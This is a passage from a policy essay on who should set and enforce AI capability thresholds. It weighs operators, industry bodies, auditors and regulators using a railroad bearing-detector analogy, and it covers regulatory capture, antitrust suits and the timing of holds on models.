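Human performance at next-token prediction is also a poor threshold. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task, although AI was then far worse than people at most work. A limit would therefore have to be a perplexity figure that experts believe corresponds to some level of danger, and nobody has shown how to find one.

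For the lead-time rule, perplexity can be measured almost continuously, but nobody knows how far it understates a model's ability. It could still serve as one of several early alerts. A large drop during training would be a good reason to start dangerous-capability tests sooner, though steady perplexity wouldn't justify skipping them.

### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when companies shape a rule to suit themselves. Large AI developers can afford evaluators, lawyers and long waits that would put a smaller rival out of business, and they could press for thresholds that they already meet.

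The concern is legitimate, but it applies more to some parts of the plan than to others. A rule that covers only the largest developers, as California's does, puts no direct burden on a start-up. A power to block training could hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. The risk of capture is greatest in details such as who writes the tests and which results count as passing. If a government relies on developers' staff to write the tests because nobody else understands the models, it could end up giving the developers' own thresholds the force of law. Industry opposition doesn't prove that a rule is good either, since the railroads might object equally to a useful mandate and a wasteful one.

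Developers who agree on limits among themselves, without the government, are subject to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower AI development, according to The Associated Press. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

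The railroads' common 170°F rule affects customers only through occasional delays, but a shared limit on AI systems' abilities restricts the product itself. That makes it look much more like an agreement to hold back competition, whatever its purpose. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safe for companies to share test methods and warnings of danger. It would help less with a binding agreement to stop at a certain level of ability, though a government could impose that limit by law without any agreement between the companies.

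### Comparing the four setters

| Setter | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Highest for its own system | Days to months | Lowest | Full control inside the company, including the power to waive its own rule |
| Industry body | High, if members share data | Weeks to years | Low, because members fund and run it | Some, if members need to belong |
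| Independent auditor | Depends on access | Weeks to months | High only if the operator can't choose or dismiss it | None without a law or contract |
| Regulator | Low, unless it can demand data | Usually years | High, but open to lobbying and politics | Highest |

An industry body has information that no single operator has. The railroads' association could compare 150 algorithms and choose a common one, and it announced the 170°F standard within weeks. But its members tend to agree on what most of them can accept, and the 170°F standard was well above the strictest alarm level that any of them already used.

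The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, lacks the railroad association's power over its members. Railroads need common rules because they constantly exchange cars, but an AI developer can leave its industry group and keep selling the same product. An AI association would therefore be better suited to sharing tests than to enforcing a limit.

The US imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Governments can act this quickly when they already have the power to stop something, but they take years to write a detailed technical rule. A sensible law would therefore give the regulator emergency powers immediately and let it develop the thresholds over time. The Fable 5 controls also show the risk of acting fast with little knowledge, since weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

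### Splitting the work

No single body has all four qualities, but different bodies could do different parts of the job. A government could set the tolerable risk, because that means deciding how much danger to impose on the public. A technical body that pools operators' data could design the test and work out which result corresponds to that risk. An independent auditor could then check the results.

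Suppose a regulator decides that detectors must catch at least 95% of failing bearings with 20 minutes to spare. The railroads' association would use its members' records to find a combination of temperature, trend rule and spacing that meets this requirement. An auditor would then count catches and misses. Catching 59 confirmed failures in a row would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the detectors meet the requirement, by the same calculation used earlier for refused queries.

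Accidents alone can't supply that evidence. Allan Zarembski, a rail safety expert quoted by Fortune, said overheated bearings cause only a handful of derailments a year. A system that misses five failing bearings a year meets the standard only if it catches at least 95 others in time. To count those, the auditor needs the record of each alert and the mechanics' findings, which is why the gap in the Railway Safety Act's record-keeping rule matters.

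The same division would suit the AI threshold for automated research fairly well. A government could decide that a doubling in the pace of progress calls for stronger safeguards, a technical body could define how to measure the pace, and an auditor could apply the definition. Someone other than the developer would then rule on a borderline figure, like METR's 1.97 for Anthropic.

Biology is harder because nobody can convert a tolerable number of deaths into a test score with much confidence. The technical body would have to choose a cautious score, publish its reasons, and revise the score as evidence comes in. Separating the two choices still helps, because critics could see whether a change came from new evidence about the danger or from a decision to accept more danger. When one company makes both choices, it can easily present a decision to accept more danger as a response to new evidence.

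Splitting the work also means a warning can get lost or delayed in more places. If the auditor takes 30 days and the regulator another 30, those 60 days count toward the response time in the lead-time rule. At 14 points a year, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 2.3 points in that time. The operator should therefore have to hold back the model or stop the train as soon as an alarm goes off, and the other bodies' only decision should be when the operator may proceed. If they miss their deadline, the hold should continue until the regulator gives written reasons for ending it.
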